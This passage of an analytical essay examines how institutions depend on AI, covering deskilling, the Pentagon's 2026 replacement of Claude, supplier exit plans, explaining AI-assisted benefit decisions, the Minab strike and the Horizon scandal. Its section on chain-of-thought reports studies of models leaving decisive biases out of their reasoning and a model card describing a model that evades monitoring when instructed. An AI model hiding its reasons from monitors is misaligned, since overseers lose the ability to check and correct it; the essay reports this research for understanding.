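Rotating staff through manual work would address the weakness in AccComp's safeguard, which depended on one person. If each of an agency's 40 caseworkers spent one week in ten deciding claims by hand, four would be doing so at any time. The agency would be paying four salaries for about 100 decisions a week that the AI could have made, but everyone would get about five weeks of practice a year, and no single resignation could remove the skill. Staff who had never learned the work would need an experienced colleague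 beside them, so the agency should start the rotation before those colleagues retire.

These costs are easier to estimate than the benefits. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues left for future research the question of which safeguards keep people skilled when they use automation. Until there is better evidence, an institution can at least test its own staff from time to time, which AccComp never did.

### Which skills can an institution let go?

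Losing a skill often does no harm. Rosenbluth quotes Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, asking whether it matters if AI makes doctors worse at working unaided. Many doctors today would struggle to examine a heart and lungs without a stethoscope, as doctors did in the eighteenth century, but nobody thinks hospitals should run drills for that. Practising an obsolete skill also takes time that staff could spend on a useful one.

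Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist at University College Hospital in London, replies that AI is different because people have to keep supervising it. Developers train a system at one point in time, and its performance can change, sometimes for the worse, as the world around it changes. Stethoscopes don't have this problem. They are also cheap, and a supplier can't disable all of a hospital's stethoscopes at once.

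Ahmad's reply doesn't show that staff must keep every skill AI has replaced. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) quotes Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, who hopes that people will think about which skills they want to keep and which they are willing to outsource. An institution can make that choice by asking how long it could manage if the task weren't done and whether its staff need the skill to judge the AI's work. By both tests, a library could probably let its cataloguing skills fade, but a benefits agency should keep some people who can decide claims.

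AccComp could have safely done without some of the knowledge it lost. Few firms need accountants who can calculate hundreds of depreciation figures quickly by hand. But its accountants were legally responsible for the reports, so they needed to know that the depreciation differences had to be allocated and to recognise when a report lacked this step. Psychologists distinguish knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something, and the first is often much easier to maintain. One of AccComp's staff suggested that the system include a description of what it does at each step. The description would have protected the firm only if people read it, and the old program's explanations had gone largely unread.

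AccComp eventually tried to automate the repetitive parts of the work again. It also began to expect accountants to solve problems among themselves and turn to the team leader only as a last resort.

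## What happens when one AI supplier is replaced by another

AccComp gave up its fixed-assets program without getting an equivalent replacement, but an institution that loses an AI model will usually look for another one. In 2026, for example, the US Defense Department removed Anthropic's Claude from its systems and moved the work to other companies' models. The change tested the department's substitutability, its ability to replace one AI system with another, but not its ability to work without AI.

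### The order to remove Claude

Claude was the first AI model approved for the military's classified networks. Mathews (2026) reported in Fortune that the military used it mainly through the software company Palantir, which operates the Maven Smart System. Analysts use Maven to organise satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence, and language models then help with tasks such as identifying possible targets.

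The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose and rejected Anthropic's two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Harris and Cho write in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the company made these exceptions because it did not think current models were reliable enough for such weapons and held that such surveillance violates fundamental rights. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out.

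On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally determined that keeping Claude in the department's systems posed a "significant supply chain risk". According to National Law Review, the department's chief information officer then ordered the removal of all Anthropic products within 180 days, or by about the end of August, and barred contractors from using them in the department's work.

This was a mild withdrawal. The department set its own deadline and kept using Claude in the meantime, and Clubic reports that Anthropic offered to help it move to another system. An institution whose supplier went bankrupt would have none of these advantages.

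### What the users lost

In March, Reuters interviewed Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors, many of whom thought Claude was better than the alternatives. One official said in the report, carried by Air Force Times, that staff were now doing some searches of large datasets by hand, with tools such as Excel. Software developers were losing Claude Code, a programming tool that was in wide use, and would also lose the agents they had built with it to sift through vast amounts of data. Maven had the same problem on a larger scale because it used prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) built with Claude Code. A source quoted in CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven.

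Some of what the department lost was therefore its own work. To build an agent, a developer has to decide what to search for, in what order, and what to do with odd results. If those decisions exist only in a tool made for one model, the institution may have to make them again when that model is replaced. It can limit the loss by keeping a plain description of each agent's job and a set of test cases with known answers. AccComp had kept no such record of its old program.

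These accounts are limited evidence because they came from people who liked Claude, mostly spoke anonymously, and described the first weeks of the change, when disruption tends to be worst. One senior official did not sympathise with the developers and said they should not rely on a single tool.

Replacing the model also meant certifying the new systems for military use. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that this could take 12 to 18 months.

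### Seven months to switch

Some staff put off replacing Claude. A Pentagon technologist said they were still using it to create workflows, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay in the hope of a settlement. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the president's directive, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, put Anthropic back on its lists. Civilian agencies that delayed may have avoided changing suppliers twice in a month. In October the GSA agreed a 40 per cent discount on Claude for public bodies. Business Today reports that Anthropic estimates about 500 federal, state and local organisations now use the model.

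The Defense Department's removal order rested on a separate law and stayed in force. On 10 September Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". On 5 October, about five weeks after the deadline, the department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

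However, the BBC's sources in *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, reprinted by MyJoyOnline, said the department was still using Claude a week before the announcement, for analysis and in operations against Iran. Several described its use through Maven, though it is unclear whether they meant in the final weeks. Michael and the sources could both be right if his account holds for Maven and theirs for the remaining tenth of the work. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, took the delay as a sign that such systems are "not just plug and play".

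Still, seven months is much less than Saunders estimated. The department may have hurried the certification, or Saunders may have been too pessimistic. The department also had plenty of help, because by 1 May it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems. A county hospital could not expect eight technology companies to compete for its business within weeks.

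### "No operational impact"

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS on 11 October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude without affecting operations. He said it now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). People building applications choose among these models.

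His claim is hard to reconcile with the March accounts if "impact" includes lost time, since staff who search data in Excel work more slowly. But he may have meant that no military operation was cancelled or delayed, which could be true even if thousands of people were frustrated that spring. Maven's users may also have had less trouble than staff elsewhere in the department. A count of late reports and postponed missions would be better evidence than anyone's impressions.

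Sankar knows the system well, but he also has a stake in the answer. Palantir's Maven-related contracts with the department and other security agencies could be worth more than $1 billion. In March the Pentagon reportedly made Maven a "program of record". Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026) explains that this status makes Maven easier to adopt across the military. Sankar said that the ability to choose and switch models has driven Palantir's commercial growth, so a painless switch is good advertising. He seems to have no grudge against Anthropic, and says in *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) that Palantir still works with the company.

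Michael, who had defended the move, was also positive. He said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. In March a contractor had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question, but the model may have improved in the six months since. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to features missing from the department's own AI platform, such as the ability to build agents, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

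It may also be too early to know. AccComp's accountants took at least a year to notice that nobody was making some entries, and a model that overlooks a certain kind of evidence could leave a similar gap in an intelligence report.

### Fifty planners

In the same interview, Sankar said that it once took 50 people two weeks to plan 1,000 strikes to be carried out in a single day, and that one person can now do it in four hours. His company works in this field, so his figures are best treated as rough. If each person worked 40 hours a week, the old method took 4,000 hours of work, a thousand times as much as the new one.

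When the department replaced Claude, the one planner got different software. If she can still plan 1,000 strikes in four hours and her plans are as good, the replacement has succeeded. But her success doesn't show whether the military could still find 50 people who know how to do that work without AI, or whether they could work together after years in other jobs. Without AI, she would need nearly two years to do it alone. Even with all 50 people available, a headquarters used to getting a plan in an afternoon would wait two weeks.

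The staff who went back to Excel are the closest the case comes to evidence of working without AI. The official who described their work called the change wasteful, but the staff could evidently still do those searches. Searching a dataset is much easier than planning a day of air strikes, though, and nobody seems to have tried planning the strikes by hand.

Some managers are encouraging more reliance on AI. One official told Vincent that staff may not submit work unless they have run it through AI at least once. This is a sensible way to make people learn a new tool, but it also means the department could become more dependent on AI in the same year that it becomes less dependent on Anthropic.

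### Restrictions as a supply risk

The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. On 25 September the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld one of them by two votes to one. The law in that case covers the risk that any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's motive made no difference.

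The judges thought the department reasonably feared that a critical defence system might "fail to engage", because Anthropic could enforce its contract terms through training (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). They also noted that Claude's restrictions had already stopped it from doing things that government users asked for. This reasoning is close to the control view of capacity, which holds that a supplier's power to restrict a system matters even before the supplier uses that power.

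That reasoning has no obvious limit. National Law Review points out that the government could now designate a software company merely because it can cut off customers who don't pay, or because it can send out updates. Most companies that rent out a model can do both, including those that took over Claude's work. The reasoning seems to me to describe dependence correctly, but it would be a very broad ground for excluding a company. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant to stop things like sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish a US company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

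In California, Judge Rita Lin had struck down the parallel designation on 27 August. The law in that case applies only to an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that a company enforcing its contract in good faith is not one. She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that she called the designation "unlawful retaliation". The California ruling still stands, but it doesn't stop the department from keeping Claude out of its own systems.

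On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court's decision will concern what a supplier may build into its product, so the department could win and still be unable to plan a campaign without AI.

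### Eighteen days without two models

In June 2026 a government order interrupted AI services for customers who had no part in the Pentagon dispute. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5 for a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Harris and Cho report that Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored the service.

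American customers therefore lost access under an order aimed at foreigners. The network defenders, whom Anthropic had supplied in collaboration with the US government, lost access too. Good accounts of how customers coped are hard to find. The order named only two models, so customers could have gone back to an older version of Claude or used another company's model. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, too short for many people to rebuild their work around it, let alone forget how they had worked before. The same order would do far more damage to an institution that had used a model for five years.

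An older Claude model would have been an adequate fallback in June, but it would have been useless to the Defense Department, whose order covered everything Anthropic made. An institution therefore has to decide which events its fallback needs to cover. A contract with a long notice period would not have helped in either case, because a supplier can't honor the notice period if its government forbids it to.

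### What an exit plan proves

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to plan for losing the supplier of any computing service, including rented AI, that supports a critical or important function. Their exit strategy must let them leave the supplier without disrupting their business, breaking other rules or giving customers worse service.

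The firm must write down its plan for leaving a supplier, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. The firm must also identify alternatives and work out how to move the service and its data to another provider or bring them in-house. The contract must include a transition period in which the old supplier keeps the service running.

A tested plan is good evidence that a firm can replace its supplier, because the firm knows where its data is and has seen a second system do the job. An untested plan is much weaker evidence, because the replacement it names may read the firm's files badly or need six months of certification. Even a good plan may assume an orderly departure. If a government order stops the service overnight, as in June, the firm has no transition period.

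Suppose a bank's AI reviews 10,000 suspicious payments a day, and the bank still employs 20 analysts who can each review 50. Its exit plan names a second AI system, and the bank has shown that it can switch over in a weekend. The bank has done well by the standards of an exit plan. But if both systems fail, the analysts can review only 1,000 payments a day, and the other 9,000 must wait or go through unchecked. The Act separately requires firms to test their continuity plans for computer failures at least once a year. The bank would discover the shortfall if it ran this test with both AI systems off.

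Exit plans can also conflict with one another. If 50 banks rent from one supplier and all name the same backup, the backup may not have enough computers to take them all at once. Each bank's plan could pass its own test and still fail when the other 49 needed the backup too, because a bank can't learn from its own test what the others will do. The Act requires firms to consider whether they rely too heavily on one supplier, and it gives European supervisors powers over the suppliers that matter most to the financial system.

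### When every supplier fails at once

Having several suppliers is still valuable. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes defence leaders realising how indispensable Anthropic had become and what they risked by losing it. Michael later said that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its rivals.

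Having several suppliers protects an institution less if a single event could stop them all. Suppose the southern benefits agency has three suppliers, and each has a one-in-fifty chance of cutting it off in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, the agency will lose all three in the same year about once in 125,000 years. If there is also a one-in-200 chance each year of an event that stops all of them, the agency should expect to lose all its AI about once in 200 years. Adding a fourth supplier exposed to the same event would make almost no difference.

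A government order is the most obvious event that could cut off several AI suppliers at once. All the companies Sankar named as replacements are American, so an order like the one in June, if extended to every advanced model, could reach them all. A European hospital that had contracts with three of them could then lose all three, and only a model on its own machines would keep running.

Suppliers may also reach a customer through the same intermediary. The Defense Department now uses several companies' models, but Maven's users still reach them through Palantir. If Maven went down, they would lose access to every model they use through it. The department has reduced its dependence on Anthropic but not on Palantir, and making Maven a program of record has probably increased its dependence on Palantir.

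Ordinary maintenance could have a similar effect. In November 2026, a surge of technology outages hit US government agencies and large companies, including some of the biggest banks. In CBS News' *Full transcript of "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan," Nov. 22, 2026* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blames the banks' trouble on patches to their security systems. If several AI suppliers installed the same faulty patch in the same week, their customers could lose the main system and the backup at once, though these outages aren't evidence that AI suppliers fail together.

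Suppliers can also all refuse the same uses. The Defense Department could replace Claude because other companies were willing to sell to it on terms it accepted. If they had all insisted on Anthropic's two exceptions, having eight more suppliers would not have helped the department with the disputed uses.

The southern agency can prepare for losing one supplier by practising the switch to another. If it leaves the backup model running during its quarterly drill, it will practise only that switch. It has to turn both models off to find out what its eight caseworkers can do without them.

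## Whether an institution can explain decisions that AI helped to make

An agency may go years without losing access to its AI, but it has to explain its decisions every week. Suppose the southern benefits agency refuses Elena's disability claim, and she asks why. Her caseworker approved the AI's draft without working through the claim.

The caseworker can say that the agency has refused Elena's claim. She can probably also give the rule, for example that a claimant must be unable to work for at least a year. To give the actual reasons for the refusal, she would need to know, for instance, that the AI took a hopeful line in the doctor's letter to mean that Elena would recover by spring. To say what would have changed the result, she would need to know whether a clearer letter from a specialist would have been enough.

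An agency can have some of these abilities without the others. Anyone who knows the rule can write a convincing paragraph applying it to Elena, even if the AI really refused her because of a gap in her work history. An agency can also rerun the claim with a different letter to find out what would have changed the result, even if it doesn't know the reasons for the decision. Elena may care most about that, since it tells her whether a new letter is worth getting.

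An institution understands its own decision when it can do all of these things and its answers are true. One employee may know the law and another the software, as long as they can put together an answer when Elena asks.

### Why public bodies owe reasons

Elena can't take her claim to another benefits agency. The agency's reasons for its decision help her decide whether to appeal, and they let a court check that the agency followed the law. Having to write down reasons also makes officials check that they have them.

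The Dutch General Administrative Law Act requires a public authority's decision to rest on sound reasons. The authority must normally state those reasons when it announces the decision and, if possible, cite the legal provision it relied on. In 2017 the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, applied this duty to AERIUS, a program the government had used to calculate how much nitrogen farms and other projects would deposit on protected natural areas. The court held that an authority relying on such a program must publish the choices, data and assumptions behind it, because otherwise nobody could check or contest the results.

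Dutch lawyers ask whether the stated reasons can "carry" the decision, meaning whether they are good enough to justify it. This is slightly different from asking whether those reasons led to the decision, so a refusal letter could pass the test even if its author reached the result for some other reason and wrote the letter to defend it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The duty to give reasons was already law when the Dutch tax authority's benefits office wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. Working parents can claim a benefit towards childcare costs. The office pays it in advance and settles the amount later. After a fraud scandal in 2013, politicians pressed the office to be stricter.

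The office found suspects in two ways. A fraud team looked for childminding agencies that it thought were helping parents cheat, then stopped the benefits of those agencies' customers as a group. The office also began using a "risk classification model" to score applications. The model was trained on past applications that staff had marked correct or incorrect, and staff checked the highest-scoring new applications by hand. One of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

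According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials doing these checks weren't told why an application had scored highly. They could ask a parent for contracts and bank statements, but they couldn't tell her why they had picked her, or notice that her nationality had counted against her. Parents often couldn't find out what would change the decision either, because the office asked for evidence without making clear what was missing. When some of them obtained their files in 2019, many of the pages were blacked out.

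Officials could explain why the debts were so large. The office held that a parent who couldn't account for part of her childcare costs was entitled to nothing. If she had received €12,000 and couldn't prove she had paid €400 of her own share, she had to repay all of it. The Council of State upheld this reading of the law until October 2019. The rule was clear, but it may well have done more harm than the model.

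Several official inquiries followed:

- The National Ombudsman reported in 2017 on 232 families caught up in the investigation of a single childminding agency. He found their treatment disproportionately harsh and recommended compensation.
- A committee led by the former minister Piet Hein Donner found "institutional bias" in the same investigation in 2019.
- The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that using nationality in the risk model was unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that in 2018 the tax authority still held records of a second nationality for about 1.4 million people, years after it should have deleted them. It later imposed a fine of €2.75 million.
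- A parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the benefits office.

The government resigned in January 2021, and by 2025 officials had recognised about 40,000 parents as victims. It is hard to say how many of them the model selected, because the fraud team chose many families based on the agency they used. The team could have explained why it suspected those families, but using a suspect agency was very weak evidence of fraud. If the office had had to begin each letter with "we are checking you because of your childminder" or "because you are not a Dutch citizen", somebody would probably have objected sooner.

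### Asking the AI for its reasons

The Dutch model produced only a score, whereas a language model can produce a page of reasons. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and Elena's caseworker could paste it into the refusal letter. But this text is also an output of the model, and it may leave out something that affected the decision.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. They made pairs of applications that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's gender or religion, and looked for differences that changed the decisions but rarely appeared as reasons in the models' reasoning. One test used 2,500 loan applications and varied a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7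 percentage points more often. Where the decision changed, religion appeared as a reason in only 12.4 per cent of the responses.

In one such pair, the applicants had identical finances. In the reasoning for the refusal, the debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable problem, while in the reasoning for the approval, good credit outweighed the same ratio. A loan officer would probably have accepted either explanation. If a factor of this strength were present in half of the southern agency's 2,000 weekly claims, it would shift the balance by about 37 decisions a week, and nobody could detect the shift by reading the letters one at a time.

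But the effects were small, roughly three to five points in the hiring test, and the confidence intervals for about a third of the biases included zero. In most other combinations of model and factor, the reasoning did cite the factor. So a chain of thought often contains useful information, but an agency can't assume it is complete.

Models also have trouble identifying what would have changed their answers. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) gave seven models simple prediction tasks, such as judging from age and education whether a person earned more than $50,000. They collected each model's answer for every possible combination of attributes, 1,920 in the income task, so they knew which changes would flip the answer. Then they asked each model to alter a case so that its answer would flip, and tested the altered case on the same model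 in a fresh session.

On the income task, the altered cases flipped the answer 97 per cent of the time, but the changes were usually much larger than necessary. In a similar task about house prices, OpenAI's o3 often proposed the largest house the task allowed, which is like telling Elena that she would have qualified if she had been far more ill. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the proportion that flipped the answer on the income task fell to 36 per cent. A claimant who relied on such advice could get a new doctor's letter, apply again and be refused again.

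Neither experiment used the strongest models of late 2026, and other research is mixed. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models acknowledge relying on a hint in the question less than 20 per cent of the time, though they are more faithful than models without reasoning training. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that a chain of thought tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. A model might need one to add up Elena's contributions over 20 years, but probably not to decide whether her doctor sounds convincing.

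Newer models won't necessarily be easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra has lower "monitorability" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is roughly how well an observer can tell what a model is doing, here by reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The model card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

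OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. No benefits agency would tell its AI to hide its reasons, so the tests are weak evidence about ordinary letters refusing benefits. But they are a good reason for an agency to retest the AI's explanations whenever it moves to a newer model.

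### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound. Whether AI contributed to the error is still in dispute.

The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, which ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry described a series of preventable failures, beginning with intelligence that still listed the site as military although satellite images had shown a separate school for years. An analyst had noticed the changes by 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main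 targeting database. Planners had little time to finalise more than 1,000 targets for the first day. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian harm, which cut Central Command's team from ten people to one. Nobody from these units reviewed the site.

The officials also said that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven, the Palantir system that Claude once supported. These staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Clubic reports that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS that Bloomberg's account of over-reliance was inaccurate. He thought human error was likely but deferred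 to the final report.

Other accounts also emphasise human error. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former military officials and others who blamed the analysts who built the target lists. He argues that AI might have prevented the strike, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. CNN's sources, quoted in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, said that people saved time by ignoring warnings in the Pentagon's target-development platform to re-verify old intelligence. This is almost the opposite of waiting for a warning that never came, but both could be true if the sources were describing different systems or different staff.

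Official findings establish less than the press reports suggest. UN investigators concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. That finding does not establish how much of the blame belongs to AI. The Pentagon has not released its own report. In October its advisers planned to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. A Russian news item drawing on The Atlantic, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), said on 22 November that the causes were still undisclosed.

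If Bloomberg's sources are right, some of the people who relied on Maven misunderstood what it checked. If anyone had asked them before the strike why the site was still on the list, they might have cited a check that nobody had made. The Pentagon may understand the decision much better now. The officials said the report had been nearly complete for months, and its investigators seem to have traced the error through several offices and databases. If so, the department can explain the strike but is choosing not to, which is a failure of accountability rather than capacity.

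### People make up reasons too

Human officials may be no better than AI at reporting what drove their decisions. In the 1970s the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. The shoppers said they had chosen on quality, and none mentioned position.

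Large organisations can understand themselves just as poorly. A committee can reach a result that none of its members' own reasons would support. For years, the Dutch benefits office did not understand what it was doing to families, mostly through decisions that people made. It would be odd to demand that an agency using AI have self-knowledge that no agency has ever had.

The law seems to accept explanations that omit what actually led to a decision, because it asks for reasons that justify the decision. If a caseworker refuses a claim while in a bad mood, but the claimant plainly fails the one-year rule, the refusal is still correct. An AI's hidden reasons matter just as little in such a case. They matter when the evidence would support either result, as it did for the two loan applicants, because the agency can then write a sound letter for either one, and the unstated factor determines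 which letter it sends.

This problem is worse with AI because one model can apply the same quirk to all 2,000 claims, whereas the prejudices of 80 caseworkers differ and may partly cancel out.

But an agency can also test a model in a way it can't test a person. It can rerun Elena's case in a new session with one fact changed, as often as it likes, whereas a caseworker who has already refused her can't forget the case and decide it afresh. The results should usually be stable enough to be useful. When Mayne and colleagues gave one model the income task in 50 different wordings, its answers varied only in a narrow range of borderline cases. The models in that study were poor at describing what would change their answers, but the researchers could find out by experiment.

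An agency could test its refusals the same way. If it tells Elena in its letter that the doctor's prognosis decided her claim, then a worse prognosis should change the result and a different surname should not. If the agency refuses 200 claims a week and tests five facts in each, with ten runs per fact, it needs 10,000 extra runs a week. That is five times the AI's normal workload, but software can do nearly all of it. To find a bias as small as the one in the loan test, the agency would have to compare thousands of claims, which it could do a few times a year.

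Not every agency can run these tests, because they require the original documents, the instructions and the exact version of the model, as well as staff who know which facts ought to matter. If the agency rents the model, the supplier may retire that version before an appeal is heard. The tests can also show that a fact made a difference without showing how the model used it, so they don't fully explain the model's reasoning.

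It is reasonable to require a benefits agency to give reasons that would justify its decision on their own, and to have evidence that the decision depended on them. A warehouse that uses AI to choose shelves for its stock doesn't owe anyone this kind of explanation. But giving reasons is part of a benefits agency's job, so an agency that pays the right people but can't tell those it refused why is not getting reliable results, even on the results view.

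When the tests contradict the letter, a caseworker should decide the claim again from the evidence and give her own reasons. The agency's eight experienced caseworkers can together decide 200 claims a week, so redoing every refusal would leave them no time for their other checks. If the tests contradicted one refusal in ten, the caseworkers would have 20 claims to redo, less than a week's work for one of them.

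## Whether an institution can detect and correct errors when its AI is wrong or compromised

Elena's refusal may be one of many. Suppose the supplier of the southern agency's AI updates the model, and whenever a doctor says a patient should improve, the new version treats this as a forecast of full recovery. The AI now wrongly refuses 20 more claimants a week. Each refusal letter cites the right rule and a real sentence from the doctor, and everyone else gets paid on time.

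This fault is harder to notice than an outage because it looks like ordinary variation in the work. The agency normally refuses about 200 of its 2,000 weekly claims, and chance moves that figure by a dozen or so either way, so 220 refusals look like a slightly unusual week. A manager who tracked the total for a month would probably see the rise if nothing else had changed. But someone who deliberately tampered with the model could keep the errors rare enough that even she would miss them.

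Language models make this worse in two ways, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). Their fluent explanations make wrong answers more credible, and when AI agents carry out several steps of a process, a wrong judgement can pass from one step to the next. The system that refused Elena might also set the date of her next review and draft the agency's reply to her appeal.

### The steps of correction

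To correct an error made by its AI, an institution has to notice it, diagnose it, decide what to do, repair the system and correct the past cases it affected. Each step takes both knowledge and authority, and often different people hold them.

| Step | What someone has to know | What someone needs the power to do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | What a correct decision, or a normal week, looks like | Open decided files and raise a concern |
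| Diagnose | Which version, instructions and documents led to the decision | Obtain records and test runs from the supplier |
| Decide | How much harm would come from carrying on, and from stopping | Suspend the system |
| Repair | Which change removes the fault without adding another | Change the system, or make the supplier change it |
| Make good past cases | Which decisions the fault affected | Reopen cases and pay people |

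The first person to notice the fault may well be a claimant who knows that she isn't about to recover. Her complaint helps the agency find the fault only if someone treats it as possible evidence about the system as well as about her claim. If the old version of the model is still available, staff could then diagnose the fault quickly by running the disputed claims through it. If the old version approves most of them, the update is the likely cause.

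The decision then has to reach someone who can act on it, which is the point of Tran's "authoritative corrigibility". The decision is harder for an agency that can't work without its AI, because managers who know payments would stop without it have a strong motive to hope the complaint is mistaken. A tested fallback therefore also helps when the AI is compromised, because managers can accept the complaint without expecting payments to stop.

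Correcting past cases can take the most work. If the fault lasts ten weeks, the agency will have refused about 2,200 claims, some 200 of them because of the update. Its eight experienced caseworkers would need 11 weeks to decide all of these again, but far less time if they could use the records to pick out the claims with that kind of doctor's letter. They would also have to correct the files. Frimpong warns that AI output often goes back into an organisation's records as if it were accurate, and stays there after the system has gone. If Elena's file still lists her as recovering by spring, next year's caseworker may read that as a medical fact. Compensation can also be slow. Frimpong cites Dutch government reports from 2021 showing that fewer than half of the recognised victims of the childcare benefits scandal had received compensation.

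### The Post Office and Horizon

Errors can also go uncorrected long after people have noticed them, as happened at the British Post Office. From about September 1999, the company installed Horizon, an accounting and sales system, in its branches, many of which postmasters ran under contract. Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold at the end of each four- or five-week trading period. If the branch had less, the Post Office generally treated the difference as a real loss and held the postmaster liable.

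Some of the losses recorded by the Post Office's Horizon system didn't exist. The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report (2025) found that bugs in the system could create false shortfalls, and that some employees of Fujitsu, the supplier, had discovered this before Horizon reached the branches. Sir Wyn Williams, the former judge who chairs the inquiry, was also satisfied that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known it. Yet he wrote that, for practical purposes, the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

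Most of the detailed knowledge of Horizon was outside the Post Office. Fraser (2019), the High Court judge who heard the postmasters' case, pointed out in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* that Fujitsu, not the Post Office, operated the system. The Post Office still relied on Horizon's figures to prosecute people in England and Wales from 2000 to 2013, and asserted or implied in court that the data was wholly reliable.

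Postmasters began complaining about Horizon almost as soon as it arrived. In 2010 the Post Office commissioned an internal review, but its author did not investigate the alleged software problems. Computer Weekly's *Post Office executive produced one sided report* recounts that he instead asked the IT team and staff from Fujitsu, Horizon's supplier, who reassured him.

The Post Office admitted in its 2024 closing statement to the Horizon IT Inquiry that its senior people had little experience or understanding of information technology. A belief had taken hold that Horizon had no bugs and that any problems came from users' mistakes or dishonesty. Junior employees did not feel able to raise concerns with their superiors. Some executives and board members apparently didn't know that the Post Office was bringing its own prosecutions, so they could not ask what evidence it used.

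About 555 claimants took the Post Office to court, and in 2019 Fraser accepted their main arguments. According to the Law Gazette, he described its attitude to one witness as "a simple institutional obstinacy" and compared its denials to insisting that the earth is flat.

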